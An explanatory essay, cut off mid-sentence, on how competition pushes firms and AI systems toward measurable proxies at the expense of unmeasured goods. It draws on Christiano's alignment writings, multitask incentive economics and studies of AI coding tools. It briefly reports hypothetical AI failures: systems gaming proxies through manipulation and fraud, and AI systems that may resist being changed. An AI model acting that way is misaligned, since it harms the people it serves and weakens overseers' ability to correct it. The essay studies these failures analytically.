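# Market competition as a force rewarding measurable metrics over unmeasured goods

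## The argument that competition keeps firms tied to what can be measured

Organisations steer much of their work by metrics, or proxies, which are numbers that stand for something people care about, as a test score stands for learning. Unmeasured goods are things people care about that have no number in use, or have one that buyers do not see when they choose. Economists have long worried that competition rewards whoever does best on the metrics and leads organisations to neglect unmeasured goods, and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have taken up a version of this worry.

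Suppose several companies sell AI tutoring for schoolchildren. A public website lists one metric, the average gain in test scores for each company's pupils, and parents check it before they pay. The tutoring also affects an unmeasured good, whether children stay curious about a subject after the lesson, but nobody publishes anything about that, and parents could hardly compare two services on it until years later.

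Test scores and curiosity may rise together at first, since a child who comes to understand fractions will do better in the test and may also come to like them. But once a company can make money from higher scores, it has a reason to raise them by drilling the question formats that examiners reuse or by skipping whatever the test leaves out, neither of which makes children more curious. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people gain by raising it.

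People can limit the harm from Goodhart's law by changing the measure. The website could add a survey of pupils' interest, the examiners could vary their questions, and a company could start rewarding its software when pupils ask questions. YouTube made this kind of change when it stopped relying on clicks to rank videos. Continual correction means revising or adding metrics whenever someone notices a gap between metric and goal. If organisations do this reliably, an AI system optimising the wrong metric will do some damage before they give it a better one.

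The objection is that correction costs something, and that rivals who do not correct avoid the cost. It has four links:

1. Buyers act on the metric. Parents pick a tutoring service by its published gains, because curiosity does not appear on the website.
2. AI raises the metric faster than it raises what the metric stands for. A tutoring system can try thousands of versions of a lesson and keep the ones that lift scores. It has no comparable signal for curiosity.
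3. The companies that use AI in this way gain customers from the others.
4. A company that corrects alone shrinks. Suppose it moves a fifth of each lesson from drill to open-ended questions, and its published gain falls from 12 points to 10. Parents see the lost points and not the curiosity, and some of them leave.

This claim is stronger than Goodhart's law because it holds even if everyone at the fourth company knows exactly what is wrong with the metric. Unlike Goodhart's law, it requires a real trade-off, in which time spent on open questions reduces the time spent raising scores. If curious pupils also scored better within the year, the company could correct the problem without falling behind its rivals. The claim also requires that the company have little slack, meaning profit, funding or market power that would let it bear a cost its rivals avoid.

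Competition can lead firms to neglect unmeasured goods without anyone intending it. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) models agents that compete on a proxy. Each agent has an angle that describes where it directs its effort. Zero degrees means wholly towards the proxy and, in one set-up, 45 degrees means wholly towards the goal. The agents start out evenly spread, with an average of 22.5 degrees. Those with poor proxy scores, who are disproportionately goal-minded, drop out, and the offspring of lower-angle agents replace them. The average moves towards the proxy, and does so faster when competition is more intense. Goal-minded agents who survive also become discouraged and put in less effort.

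The model's results are less pessimistic than the paper's title. At competition settings from 0.1 to 0.6, performance could keep rising over time, while at 0.9 it could fall. Only the gap between proxy and goal widened steadily as competition grew. Survival in the model depends on proxy performance, which is the argument's first link in mathematical form. The simulation therefore shows what follows if buyers see only the metric, but it doesn't test whether real buyers do.

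### Where the AI version comes from

The AI version of this argument owes most to Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. A later retrospective, *What just happened?*, treats his public writings as the main arguments behind the alignment field's turn to a more pragmatic, empirical approach. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two ways things could go wrong without a sudden coup by a malicious machine, the first under the heading "You get what you measure".

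Christiano gives the example of a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, or build a good model of Bob's behaviour and use it to find what would sway him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice cannot use these methods, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between improving the life satisfaction that people report and helping them live well. In each pair, the goal that is easier to measure is already easier to pursue. In his view, machine learning, the technique of training software on data and feedback, will "widen the gap" because it can search an enormous number of strategies for those that improve the measured result.

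Christiano expects people to spot bad proxies, improve them and add restrictions "for a while". In his account, these efforts eventually fail because correcting the proxies becomes too complex for human reasoning. People then hand that work over to trial and error as well, and that process has some measurable objective of its own.

Competition plays a small part in Christiano's 2019 post. One sentence predicts that some states may slow down, but that they "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". The post uses corporations as an example of a proxy going bad: profit at first reflects value to customers, but later comes mostly from manipulation, captured regulators, extortion and theft. It never describes a firm losing its customers because it alone corrected its metric. The four-link argument is similar to the post's, but people who cite the post for it are crediting the post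 with more than it contains.

Christiano was blunter in an interview before the post, where he said that competitive pressure to develop AI is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, since no one can go slowly while others hurry. He almost immediately added that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition, because people want nicer things next year whatever their rivals do. But he was talking about pressure to develop and deploy AI fast, which is not quite the same as pressure to serve a metric.

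*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) imagines a society that is good at correcting problems as they appear. When an AI financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, people start penalising advisers for frauds that come to light later. When a factory colludes with its auditors to report a strong quarter with no revenue behind it, they audit the auditors. They also add a hundred more cameras to catch anything a single camera might miss. For a long time they can still shut down the automated economy and find out what is happening inside it, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. They therefore keep improving their measures without being able to stop and investigate. Christiano, who did not offer the story as a forecast, thought it made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, perhaps at the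 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

### The dispute over how to read the post

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, first took the 2019 post to argue that competitive pressure would force companies and governments to use narrow AI systems that optimise for easily measured targets, or lose to those that did, until the harm added up to a slow catastrophe. Christiano replied that he had not meant to limit the point to narrow systems. He was predicting that measurable goals would become even easier to pursue relative to other goals, not that the strength of competition would change. Organisations that pursue measurable goals do better and come to control a growing share of resources under whatever level of competition already exists. Ngo then added a note to his critique saying that his reading was apparently not the intended one and that he no longer fully endorsed the section.

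The withdrawal settles what Christiano meant but barely changes the competitive argument. In his reply, he endorses two of the four links, the one about AI and measurable goals and the one about rivals gaining ground. He says little about whether a particular company that sees the gap could afford to close it. Ngo's doubts about that are still worth considering, though Christiano said he disagreed with them fairly strongly.

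### Early objections

The most natural objection is that people notice when an optimiser produces nonsense. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) gives the example of George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to many planning problems. When Dantzig used it to plan his own diet, the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he relied on common sense instead. The essay argues that people try a new technique on everything, find out where it stops working, and rarely do large-scale harm along the way. It also reports no sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use.

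This is good evidence that correction works when the person harmed by a bad answer can see that it is bad. Dantzig could see the vinegar in his diet plan, and no competitor would have gained by following the plan. In the tutoring market, the person harmed cannot see the problem, and a competitor can gain from it.

Ngo objected that institutions have more room to resist competitive pressure than the argument allows. The biggest technology companies hold enormous cash reserves, and governments already regulate finance, health care and education to prevent much smaller harms than the ones Christiano describes. Ngo also thought that firms which chase crude metrics tend to lose. For instance, a company that maximises short-term customer retention ends up losing customers over the long term. Christiano answered that long-run profit, user growth and survival are easy to measure too, so the far-sighted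 company is still following a metric, just over a longer period. Each seems right about part of the problem. A tutoring company that wants families to renew for five years will avoid boring the children, which protects some of their curiosity, but it has no such reason to protect any part of their curiosity that never affects renewals. Ngo did grant that races to the bottom, in which rivals keep lowering a standard for fear of losing to each other, were plausible in a few areas, such as the addictiveness of news feeds.

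A more hopeful objection is that AI will help people think. In the comments on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah somewhat expected the measurement problem to be solved by default, because people could use capable AI systems to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman thought that anyone with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI, and that people would then largely reverse things like Facebook's click-maximising manipulation. Christiano's median expectation was also that people would avoid catastrophe. In a competitive market, how much this helps depends on who gets the help. The tutoring company may be unable to act on better analysis showing that curiosity is falling, but parents who see that analysis can choose differently, which weakens the first link in the argument.

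Tobias Baumann, also in the comments, asked why AI should make any of this worse. He said that people in organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not be biased towards measurable goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which largely means trying many things and doing more of what works. The second link therefore depends on how developers train their systems, and a change in training methods could remove it.

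### Clarke's clarification

Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) contains the plainest early statement of the fourth link. It gives five reasons why a society that saw bad proxies taking over would fail to stop them. The first is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all changed but whoever changes alone loses. Companies and governments have short-term objectives such as profit or re-election, and those that don't use AI to pursue them will probably fall behind and lose influence, even if they understand that the proxies are bad. The other reasons are that people who profit from the systems will lobby against limits, that it will be unclear whether things are going badly, that societies will lose the skills to manage without AI, and that AI systems may work against being changed.

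Clarke's present-day example was a police chief whose department uses a biased algorithm to predict crime. Dropping it would probably raise the reported crime rate and put the chief's career at greater risk. Shah replied that it is not obvious people would, on reflection, choose higher crime at higher cost with only human bias over lower crime at lower cost with a biased algorithm. Clarke accepted the point. It also applies to the tutoring market, since parents who knew everything might still prefer the two extra points.

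Clarke's historical examples are more striking. Māori tribes that failed to obtain guns were devastated in New Zealand's Musket Wars, so each tribe had good reason to trade land for weapons, and together they lost most of their say over the country's future. Electricity companies that gave up fossil fuels on their own would have lost out to those that kept burning them. Clarke picked these cases because they fit, called them far from decisive, and suggested that someone look for cases where the mechanisms failed to operate. The electricity case also differs from tutoring because much of the damage from a power station falls on people who never bought its electricity, so better-informed customers might change little. Parents do care about their own child's curiosity and only lack a way to see it. Shah thought competition was a lesser reason to expect a permanent failure than dependence on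 AI and resistance from AI systems.

Four forces could stop competition from tying companies to what can be measured in a market like the tutoring one. Parents might tell each other which services leave children bored, whatever the website shows. Some parents might pay extra for a service that protects curiosity, if they could trust the promise. A regulator could require every company to make the same correction, or a court could hold companies liable for harm that the scores don't show. And the companies could agree to cut back on drill, as far as competition law allows.

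## How rewarding one measured task draws effort from the others

Rewarding a metric can draw effort away from unmeasured goods even in an organisation with no rivals. Suppose the tutoring company employs teachers to write its lessons and considers paying them a bonus for every point that pupils gain on the test. The same teachers also look for questions that make children curious, which the test doesn't measure, and both jobs must fit into the same working week. Economists call it a multitask problem when rewarding one measured task draws effort away from others that share the same time or resources.

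Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of how rewarding one measured task draws effort from others. They had in mind a dispute over paying schoolteachers by test scores. Critics argued that teachers would stop promoting curiosity and creative thinking to drill basic skills, and that a fixed wage would do less harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom also wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when existing theory implied they should use bonuses.

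### The model

A worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which it cannot. Even task 1 is measured with noise. For example, a class may do badly because half of it had flu. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus, *a*, for each unit of measured output. A bigger bonus makes pay depend more on luck. Workers dislike this risk, so the employer has to raise the fixed sum to make up for it.

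Effort is also a burden to the worker, but Holmstrom and Milgrom don't assume that all work is unpleasant. A teacher on a fixed wage still does some drilling and some work to encourage curiosity. A bonus leads the teacher to drill more, until the money from a little more drilling would only just make up for the extra effort. If the drilling leaves less energy for other work, the teacher does less to encourage curiosity.

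As long as the worker still does some of both tasks, the best bonus for employer and worker together is

a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

- B1 and B2 are the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on task 1 and on task 2.
- C11 and C22 are the rates at which further effort on each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of that task.
- C12 is the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if they help each other.
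- r is the worker's aversion to risk, and s² is the variance of the noise in the measurement of task 1.

The fraction C12/C22 is the amount of curiosity work (task 2) that the worker drops for each extra unit of drilling (task 1). The top of the formula is therefore the value of another unit of drilling minus the value of the curiosity work it displaces. The bottom grows with the cost of the risk that the bonus puts on the worker.

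If B1, B2, C11, C22 and r·s² all equal 1 and the tasks don't affect each other (C12 = 0), the best bonus is 0.5. If the tasks compete, with C12 = 0.8, the numerator falls to 0.2 and the denominator to 1.36, so the best bonus is only about 0.15. If curiosity work is also worth twice as much as drilling (B2 = 2), the bonus is about −0.44, so the company would want to charge teachers for each point their pupils gained. Teachers could avoid the charge by letting scores fall, so in practice the company would do best with no bonus.

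A company that overlooked the second task would set the bonus at 0.5 in all three cases. In the second case, that is worse than having no bonus. Drilling rises by about 1.39 units and curiosity work falls by 1.11, a net gain of 0.28 to the company. But the company has to pay the teachers 0.47 more to make up for the added effort and risk.

A more accurate test would help less when tasks compete for effort. Removing all noise would double the best bonus for independent tasks from 0.5 to 1, but would raise it only from 0.15 to 0.2 for competing tasks. The company would gain more from a rough measure of curiosity than from improving an already good test of fractions. Continual correction therefore has to cover the tasks that have no metric, which is usually harder than refining an existing metric.

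### When fixed pay is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider jobs in which an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. If the employer offers any bonus on task 1 and none on task 2, the worker spends all their time on task 1. If the job is worthless without some of task 2, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks.

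Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. This may be because a builder who earned more by finishing early would have less reason to be careful or to give helpful advice. Commercial buyers do offer such bonuses, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think that is because they can specify and check quality more easily.

Strong incentives can also be right for one person and wrong for another in the same job. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no bonus on sales or profit. The franchisee also owned the long-run value of the business and would lose money by running it down, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would not bear that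 loss.

An employer has other ways to protect the second task. It can split the job, so that one teacher drills students for a bonus and another encourages curiosity for a fixed wage. It can also base pay on a manager's judgement as well as the metric. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) discusses this combination. Workers then have to trust the firm to pay what it promised. Better objective measures sometimes strengthen that trust, because they make the working relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its promise.

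If doing one task makes the other easier for the worker, the case for weak incentives reverses. With C12 at −0.8 and the other values back at 1, the best bonus is about 1.32, more than twice the figure for independent tasks. A teacher who works out a clear way to explain fractions for the test may find it easier to think of interesting questions about them. The formula depends on this effect on the worker, not on whether the employer gets more out of having both tasks done.

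Weak incentives preserve only the unmeasured work that people would do without a reward. If the teachers had no interest in children's curiosity, a fixed wage would do little to protect it.

### Alignment between the metric and value

In the economist George Baker's model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the problem is the metric itself. Workers follow an imperfect proxy for their contribution and put their effort in the wrong places, so the employer has to weaken incentives. A metric is only as good as the match between the actions that raise it and the actions that raise value. A strong correlation between the metric and value in past data doesn't establish that match, because by Goodhart's law the correlation may break down once workers are paid according to the metric.

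Suppose drilling and curiosity work contribute equally to value and are equally hard, doing one doesn't make the other harder, and the metric counts only drilling. If we draw value and the metric as two directions, they are 45 degrees apart, as in one set-up of the *Proxyeconomics* simulation. Even with no noise and the best possible bonus, the company gets half the net gain that a perfectly aligned metric would bring (the share is the square of the cosine of the angle).

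### An experiment in Chinese factories

The multitask prediction is hard to test because when researchers can see the quality of the work, managers usually can too. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2015) solved this problem by hiring secret inspectors. Between 2009 and 2012, they studied 126 workers who did simple packing and assembly jobs on clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked the quality of at most 5% of items and didn't record who had made them.

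After a baseline period, each worker spent one period, typically a day, with a bonus and another without it. A random half had the bonus first. The bonus paid for each unit above an hourly target and came to about 40% of base pay. In the other period, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The inspectors checked every item out of the workers' sight and traced defects to individual workers.

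The bonus raised hourly output by about 16% compared with the letter alone. The average defect rate, measured as the share of possible mistakes that a worker made, was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Hong and colleagues estimated the increase from the bonus at 72% after allowing for differences between workers. That estimate is less certain than the one for output because a quarter of the observations had no defects, and their logarithmic scale needs an adjustment to handle zeros. They report that the size of the adjustment didn't change the results.

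Defects were still rare, and output rose even after subtracting defective units. Buyers would have been worse off only if a faulty product does much more harm than a missing one, which is plausible for alarms but less so for clocks.

Nearly all of the effect came from workers whose normal pay was a fixed hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Among workers who were already paid by the piece, output rose by about 4% and defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. If so, piece-rate pay may have lowered quality long before the experiment began, and comparing these workers with their own baseline could not have detected it.

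Earlier studies that Hong and colleagues review found weaker trade-offs or none. Performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones that researchers measured. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did it no detectable harm. An economics journal that paid its referees to meet deadlines got faster reports and equally good recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' names. Only the referees' reports to authors, which were anonymous, became slightly shorter. People may look after an unrewarded task if someone who matters to them can see how well they do it.

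### Two studies of AI in programming

AI can make the measured task take much less effort without doing the same for the rest of the job. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

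By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. AI accounted for only part of that increase. After removing changes that affected all developers in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

Developers don't seem to have padded the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting up work would have made it smaller, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by a noticeable run of fixes.

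Review changed far more. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. This resembles the multitask problem but doesn't quite fit it, because nobody had to neglect careful review, the unmeasured task, for each change to get less of it. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the company's total number of pull requests tripled.

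The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It can't rule out a slow decline, because tracking reversals and quick fixes misses many defects and reveals little about whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it set no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

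In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, then interactive agents, then agents that work alone raised commits, which are saved sets of changes, by a combined 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases rose by 30%.

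Demirer and colleagues attribute most of this gap to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. A metric can therefore become misleading even if nobody tries to game it. A manager who counted lines of code would have seen a roughly seventeenfold increase, while users got 30% more releases.

The 30% is not evidence that quality fell. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from app-store ratings and downloads. New apps on Apple's store and new Chrome extensions appeared faster, and a long decline in new apps on Google's store ended, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

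### What a firm with customers would choose

Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer benefits from both tasks, so it has a reason to keep the bonus low. A company that sells to parents who can't see curiosity earns nothing from it, so B2 in the formula is 0. With C12 still at 0.8, the most profitable bonus rises from 0.15 to about 0.74.

Owners who care about curiosity for its own sake could keep the bonus at 0.15 and accept lower scores. In the Fujian factories, going without the bonus meant giving up a 29% rise in output from workers on fixed wages, although the bonus was expensive too. A company with no rivals might well accept such a loss. But a company whose customers compare prices and test scores, or a nursing home whose published grade covers only some of its care, may lose business to a rival that pays the larger bonus. The model includes only one employer, so it can't be used to estimate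 how much business would be lost.

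## How competition for buyers who see only part of quality changes what firms make

Suppose the website that lists tutoring companies' score gains also starts to list their fees. Parents who used to phone round for prices, and often gave up, can now see that one company charges £2 an hour less than another. They still can't see which company's teachers keep children curious. A company that cuts staff training to lower its fee will now take more families than before from companies that keep the training, so parents may end up with worse tutoring even though they know more about the companies.

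Dranove and Satterthwaite (1992), in *Monopolistic Competition When Price and Quality are Imperfectly Observable*, modelled a market in which this can happen. Many sellers offer somewhat different products, and each chooses a price and a level of quality. Buyers look at one seller after another and stop when another look isn't worth the trouble. They see prices and quality with some error, and they don't all agree on what counts as good quality.

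Better information about either price or quality can raise or lower welfare in this market. Clearer prices lower welfare when they lead sellers to compete so hard on price, relative to quality, that quality falls far below the best level. This can happen even though buyers care about quality.

One remedy is to fix the price, so that sellers can compete only on quality. England has tried hospital competition with negotiated prices and, later, with fixed ones. Gravelle and Sivey (2009), in *Imperfect quality information in a quality-competitive hospital market*, note that in Dranove and Satterthwaite's model, better information about quality always raises quality if information about price stays the same. They show that better information can fail to raise quality when prices are fixed and hospitals differ.

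In one model, two profit-seeking hospitals receive the same payment for each patient, and patients choose the hospital that looks better to them, though they see quality with error. If the two hospitals face similar costs of improving quality, more accurate information leads both to improve. But if one hospital's cost parameter is more than twice the other's, more accurate information can lead both to get worse. When patients have only a rough idea of quality, many are unsure which hospital is better, and a small improvement at either one wins some of them over. When they can see a wide gap clearly, nearly all of them already choose the better hospital. A small improvement then wins over few patients, so neither hospital earns much from making one.

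### Effort that only looks good

Competition can also reward work that improves a seller's reputation without improving the product. Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2004), in *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments*, study this with teachers who sell lessons to parents. A teacher can put in good effort, which raises test scores by helping children learn, or bad effort, such as cramming or cheating, which raises only the scores. Nobody knows exactly how able each teacher is, so parents estimate it from past scores and pay each teacher according to how much they expect a child to learn.

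These teachers get no bonus for a good score. They gain from one because it raises parents' estimate of their ability, and with it their future pay. An extra point this year raises next year's estimate by a fraction β. The effect then fades as newer scores replace the old one. If a teacher values next year's pay at δ times this year's, the extra point is worth

x = δβ / (1 − δ(1 − β))

in future pay. More reliable tests raise β, because parents then take each score more seriously, and so they strengthen the reward for cramming as well as for teaching.

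Parents in the model know that teachers cram, and they correctly subtract the effect from everyone's scores. But if one teacher stopped cramming, parents would still subtract the same amount, and that teacher would look less able than the rest. Every teacher therefore crams, although on average they gain nothing by it.

A worked example shows the size of the loss. Let *g* units of good effort produce 2√g units of learning, and let *b* units of bad effort inflate the score by 0.8 × 2√b. With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.95, an extra point is worth about 0.90 in future pay, so each teacher puts in 0.82 units of good effort and 0.52 units of bad effort. This produces 1.81 units of learning, for a net value of 0.47 after subtracting both kinds of effort. Weakening the reward to 0.61, the best level if nobody can reward good effort separately, would reduce learning to 1.22. But it would also reduce total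 effort by more than half, raising the net value to 0.61.

Children in this example learn more under competition. The loss is teachers' wasted effort, so the model gives less support than it may seem to the idea that competition erodes unmeasured goods. Effort on real teaching falls only if cramming takes time or energy away from it, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues leave that link out. In their model, competition can also be too weak, which happens with the numbers above if cramming is less than about a third as effective as real teaching at raising scores.

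Acemoglu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in rural Kenya that rewarded primary teachers for their pupils' test scores. The teachers held more preparation sessions, but they didn't attend more often, set more homework or change how they taught. Scores rose while the programme ran, but pupils did not keep the gains after it ended. This result is bleaker than the model's, where stronger rewards also increase good effort. However, the trial tested rewards for scores, not the effect of parents choosing between schools.

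Their evidence from pensions does come from a market. Administering Chile's privately run pension system cost about $52 a year per active member, compared with about $10 for Malaysia's government-run fund. Most of the extra cost of private systems like Chile's went on advertising and sales agents who persuaded people to switch funds, often with no apparent benefit to those who switched. The two countries differ in many other ways, so competition may not explain the whole gap.

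An organisation can sometimes protect its staff from these pressures. If teachers join a school and parents see only its average score, each teacher gets credit for just a fraction of any extra point and has less reason to cram students for the test. But an owner who can see individual results may pay more to the teachers with the best scores, because a higher average brings in more money. Parents can't see these payments, so the owner can't credibly promise not to make them. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a government running all the schools may find it easier to keep incentives weak. If scores rise everywhere, voters can't easily tell whether the minister did well or the exam was easy, so the minister gains less by inflating them.

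### Competition for talented staff

A company that pays small bonuses may also lose its best employees. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) combines Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured tasks with competition between employers. In the model, workers differ in how much measured output they can produce, and each worker's talent is known only to that worker. They do the unmeasured work, such as avoiding risks or helping colleagues, because they care about it.

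If employers could see talent, they would all offer the bonus that best balanced the two kinds of work, and competition would change only fixed salaries. When talent is hidden, the result depends on how many employers there are.

A single employer wants to avoid overpaying talented workers, who can pass as ordinary and take the contract meant for ordinary workers. A large bonus would make that contract more attractive to them, since they would earn the bonus easily. The employer therefore sets the ordinary workers' bonus too low.

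Competing employers want to attract talented workers. A higher salary would attract everyone, so they offer a smaller salary with a larger bonus, which is worth most to people who can produce a lot. Bonuses for talented workers rise above the best level, and these workers neglect unmeasured tasks.

Bénabou and Tirole give a version with simple formulas, so the two mistakes can be compared. Suppose a unit of either kind of effort is worth 2 to the firm, effort on one task makes effort on the other moderately harder (a coefficient of 0.5), and workers value a unit of unmeasured work at 1 for its own sake. Suppose also that a fifth of workers are talented and produce half a unit more than the others for the same effort. The best bonus is then 1 for everybody. A single employer pays ordinary workers a bonus of 0.91 and talented workers 1. Under perfect competition, ordinary workers get 1 and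 talented workers get 1.57.

With the larger bonus, a talented worker's measured effort rises from 0.67 to 1.42, while their unmeasured effort falls from 0.67 to 0.29. Averaged over all workers, the loss of value is about 0.043 under competition and 0.005 with a single employer. The loss here is about nine times as large under competition, although competition distorts the work of only a fifth of the staff.

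Total value rises and then falls as competition increases, so a moderate amount of competition is best. As workers find it easier to change jobs, the bonus for ordinary workers first rises towards the right level. Past a certain point, the bonus for talented workers starts to rise above that level. Employers set these bonuses too high because each one ignores how its own bonus forces the others to raise theirs to keep their best people.

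Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, described this pressure to the US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis: "this one's doing it, so how can I not do it". Weill had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but Bénabou and Tirole also review statistical evidence that more competition changes how firms pay. After two episodes of deregulation in US banking and finance, for instance, variable pay rose and fixed pay fell. Those findings link competition for customers to competition for staff, but larger bonuses don't by themselves prove that unmeasured work suffered. In the model, one warning sign is that performance pay accounts for a growing share of earnings inequality.

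Bénabou and Tirole find that deferred pay, which rewards results that take years to appear, only partly solves the problem. If long-term results are a noisier measure of a worker's contribution, they are also a poorer way to pick out talent, so firms competing for talent raise the short-term bonus by more than the long-term one. Effort on long-term work can fall even when both bonuses go up. Each firm would like to rely more on deferred pay, but can't do so while competing for talent with firms that don't.

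In the model, a legal cap on bonuses can restore the best outcome because firms then compete by raising salaries. The cap can also backfire if firms attract talented staff in other ways that waste more value than the bonuses did, such as letting them take outside work.

Bénabou and Tirole also identify cases in which competition does no such harm. Competition is always better than a single employer if doing one task makes the other easier, or if only one task matters. If workers are equally talented but differ in how much they care about unmeasured work, competition leads to the right bonuses, while a single employer pays some workers too large a bonus.

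### An illustration with a fixed budget of effort

Competition may change both how hard a firm works and how it divides its work. A small model can separate these two effects. Its numbers are invented, so they illustrate the logic but don't estimate the size of either effect in a real market.

A tutoring firm has 10 units of effort. It puts *m* units into measured work, which raises test scores, and *u* units into unmeasured work, which makes children curious. Each kind of work has diminishing returns:

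- true value = √m + √u
- perceived quality = √m + t√u

Perceived quality is the part of quality that parents see and act on when they choose. The number *t* is the share of the unmeasured benefit that they can see, and it starts at 0.2. The firm gives perceived quality a weight of *s*, which stands for the strength of competition, and gives true value a weight of 1 because its owners care about children. It therefore chooses *m* and *u* to make

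(1 + s)√m + (1 + st)√u

as large as possible. The best choice satisfies √(u/m) = (1 + st)/(1 + s).

With no competition (s = 0), the firm splits its effort evenly and true value is 4.47. At s = 1, it puts 2.65 units into unmeasured work and true value is 4.34. At s = 9, unmeasured work falls to 0.73 units and true value to 3.90. But perceived quality rises from 3.04 to 3.22 as s goes from 1 to 9, so parents would think the tutoring had improved.

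However strong competition becomes, unmeasured work never falls to zero in this example, because parents notice a small part of curiosity. As competition increases, the ratio √(u/m) approaches t, which leaves about 0.38 units of unmeasured work and a true value of 3.72.

Competition may also make the firm work harder. Suppose total effort rises from 10 units to 15 as s goes from 1 to 9. True value then rises from 4.34 to 4.77, even though unmeasured work falls to 1.09 units. Pupils are better off overall, although the firm does less than half as much as before to make them curious. True value would stay at 4.34 if total effort rose by about 24%, to 12.4 units.

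That calculation assumes that higher scores can make up for lost curiosity. A parent who rejects this trade-off would want unmeasured work to return to 2.65 units, which at s = 9 would take about 36 units in total. The calculation also leaves out the strain of extra effort. A local monopoly that wastes a third of its staff's time could go from 10 useful units to 15 without anyone working longer. For a firm whose teachers are already exhausted, 24% more effort might do more harm than good.

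How much extra effort it takes to break even depends heavily on what buyers can see:

| Share of the unmeasured benefit that buyers see (t) | Unmeasured work at s = 1 | Unmeasured work at s = 9 | True value at s = 1 | True value at s = 9 | Rise in total effort needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 4.24 | 3.46 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.65 | 0.73 | 4.34 | 3.90 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 2.32 | 4.43 | 4.29 | 6% |
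| 0.8 | 4.48 | 4.02 | 4.47 | 4.45 | 0.7% |

Competition can help even when buyers see only part of a product's quality. If they see half of the unmeasured benefit, a modest increase in firms' total effort makes up for a worse split of that effort between measured and unmeasured benefits. Competition is most likely to help when buyers see most of what matters, or when firms were making little effort before they had rivals. Harm is most likely when buyers see almost none of the unmeasured benefit and firms were already working hard.

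Measured work increases between s = 1 and s = 9 in every row, including the first, where true value falls by nearly a fifth. A researcher looking only at published scores would count competition as a success in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to track results that buyers couldn't see when they chose, such as death rates that hospitals had not yet published.

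## Why a firm that notices the gap may be unable to close it alone

Suppose competition has pushed two tutoring firms in the same market to the limit in the last example. Each puts only 0.38 of its 10 units of effort into making children curious, which gives a true value of 3.72. An even split would give 4.47. The head of one firm works this out and moves to the even split, while the other firm changes nothing.

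Parents see only a fifth of the unmeasured benefit, so the firm that corrected now looks worse to them. Its perceived quality falls from 3.22 to 2.68, a gap of 0.54. Economists often use a logistic curve to turn a gap like this into a market share:

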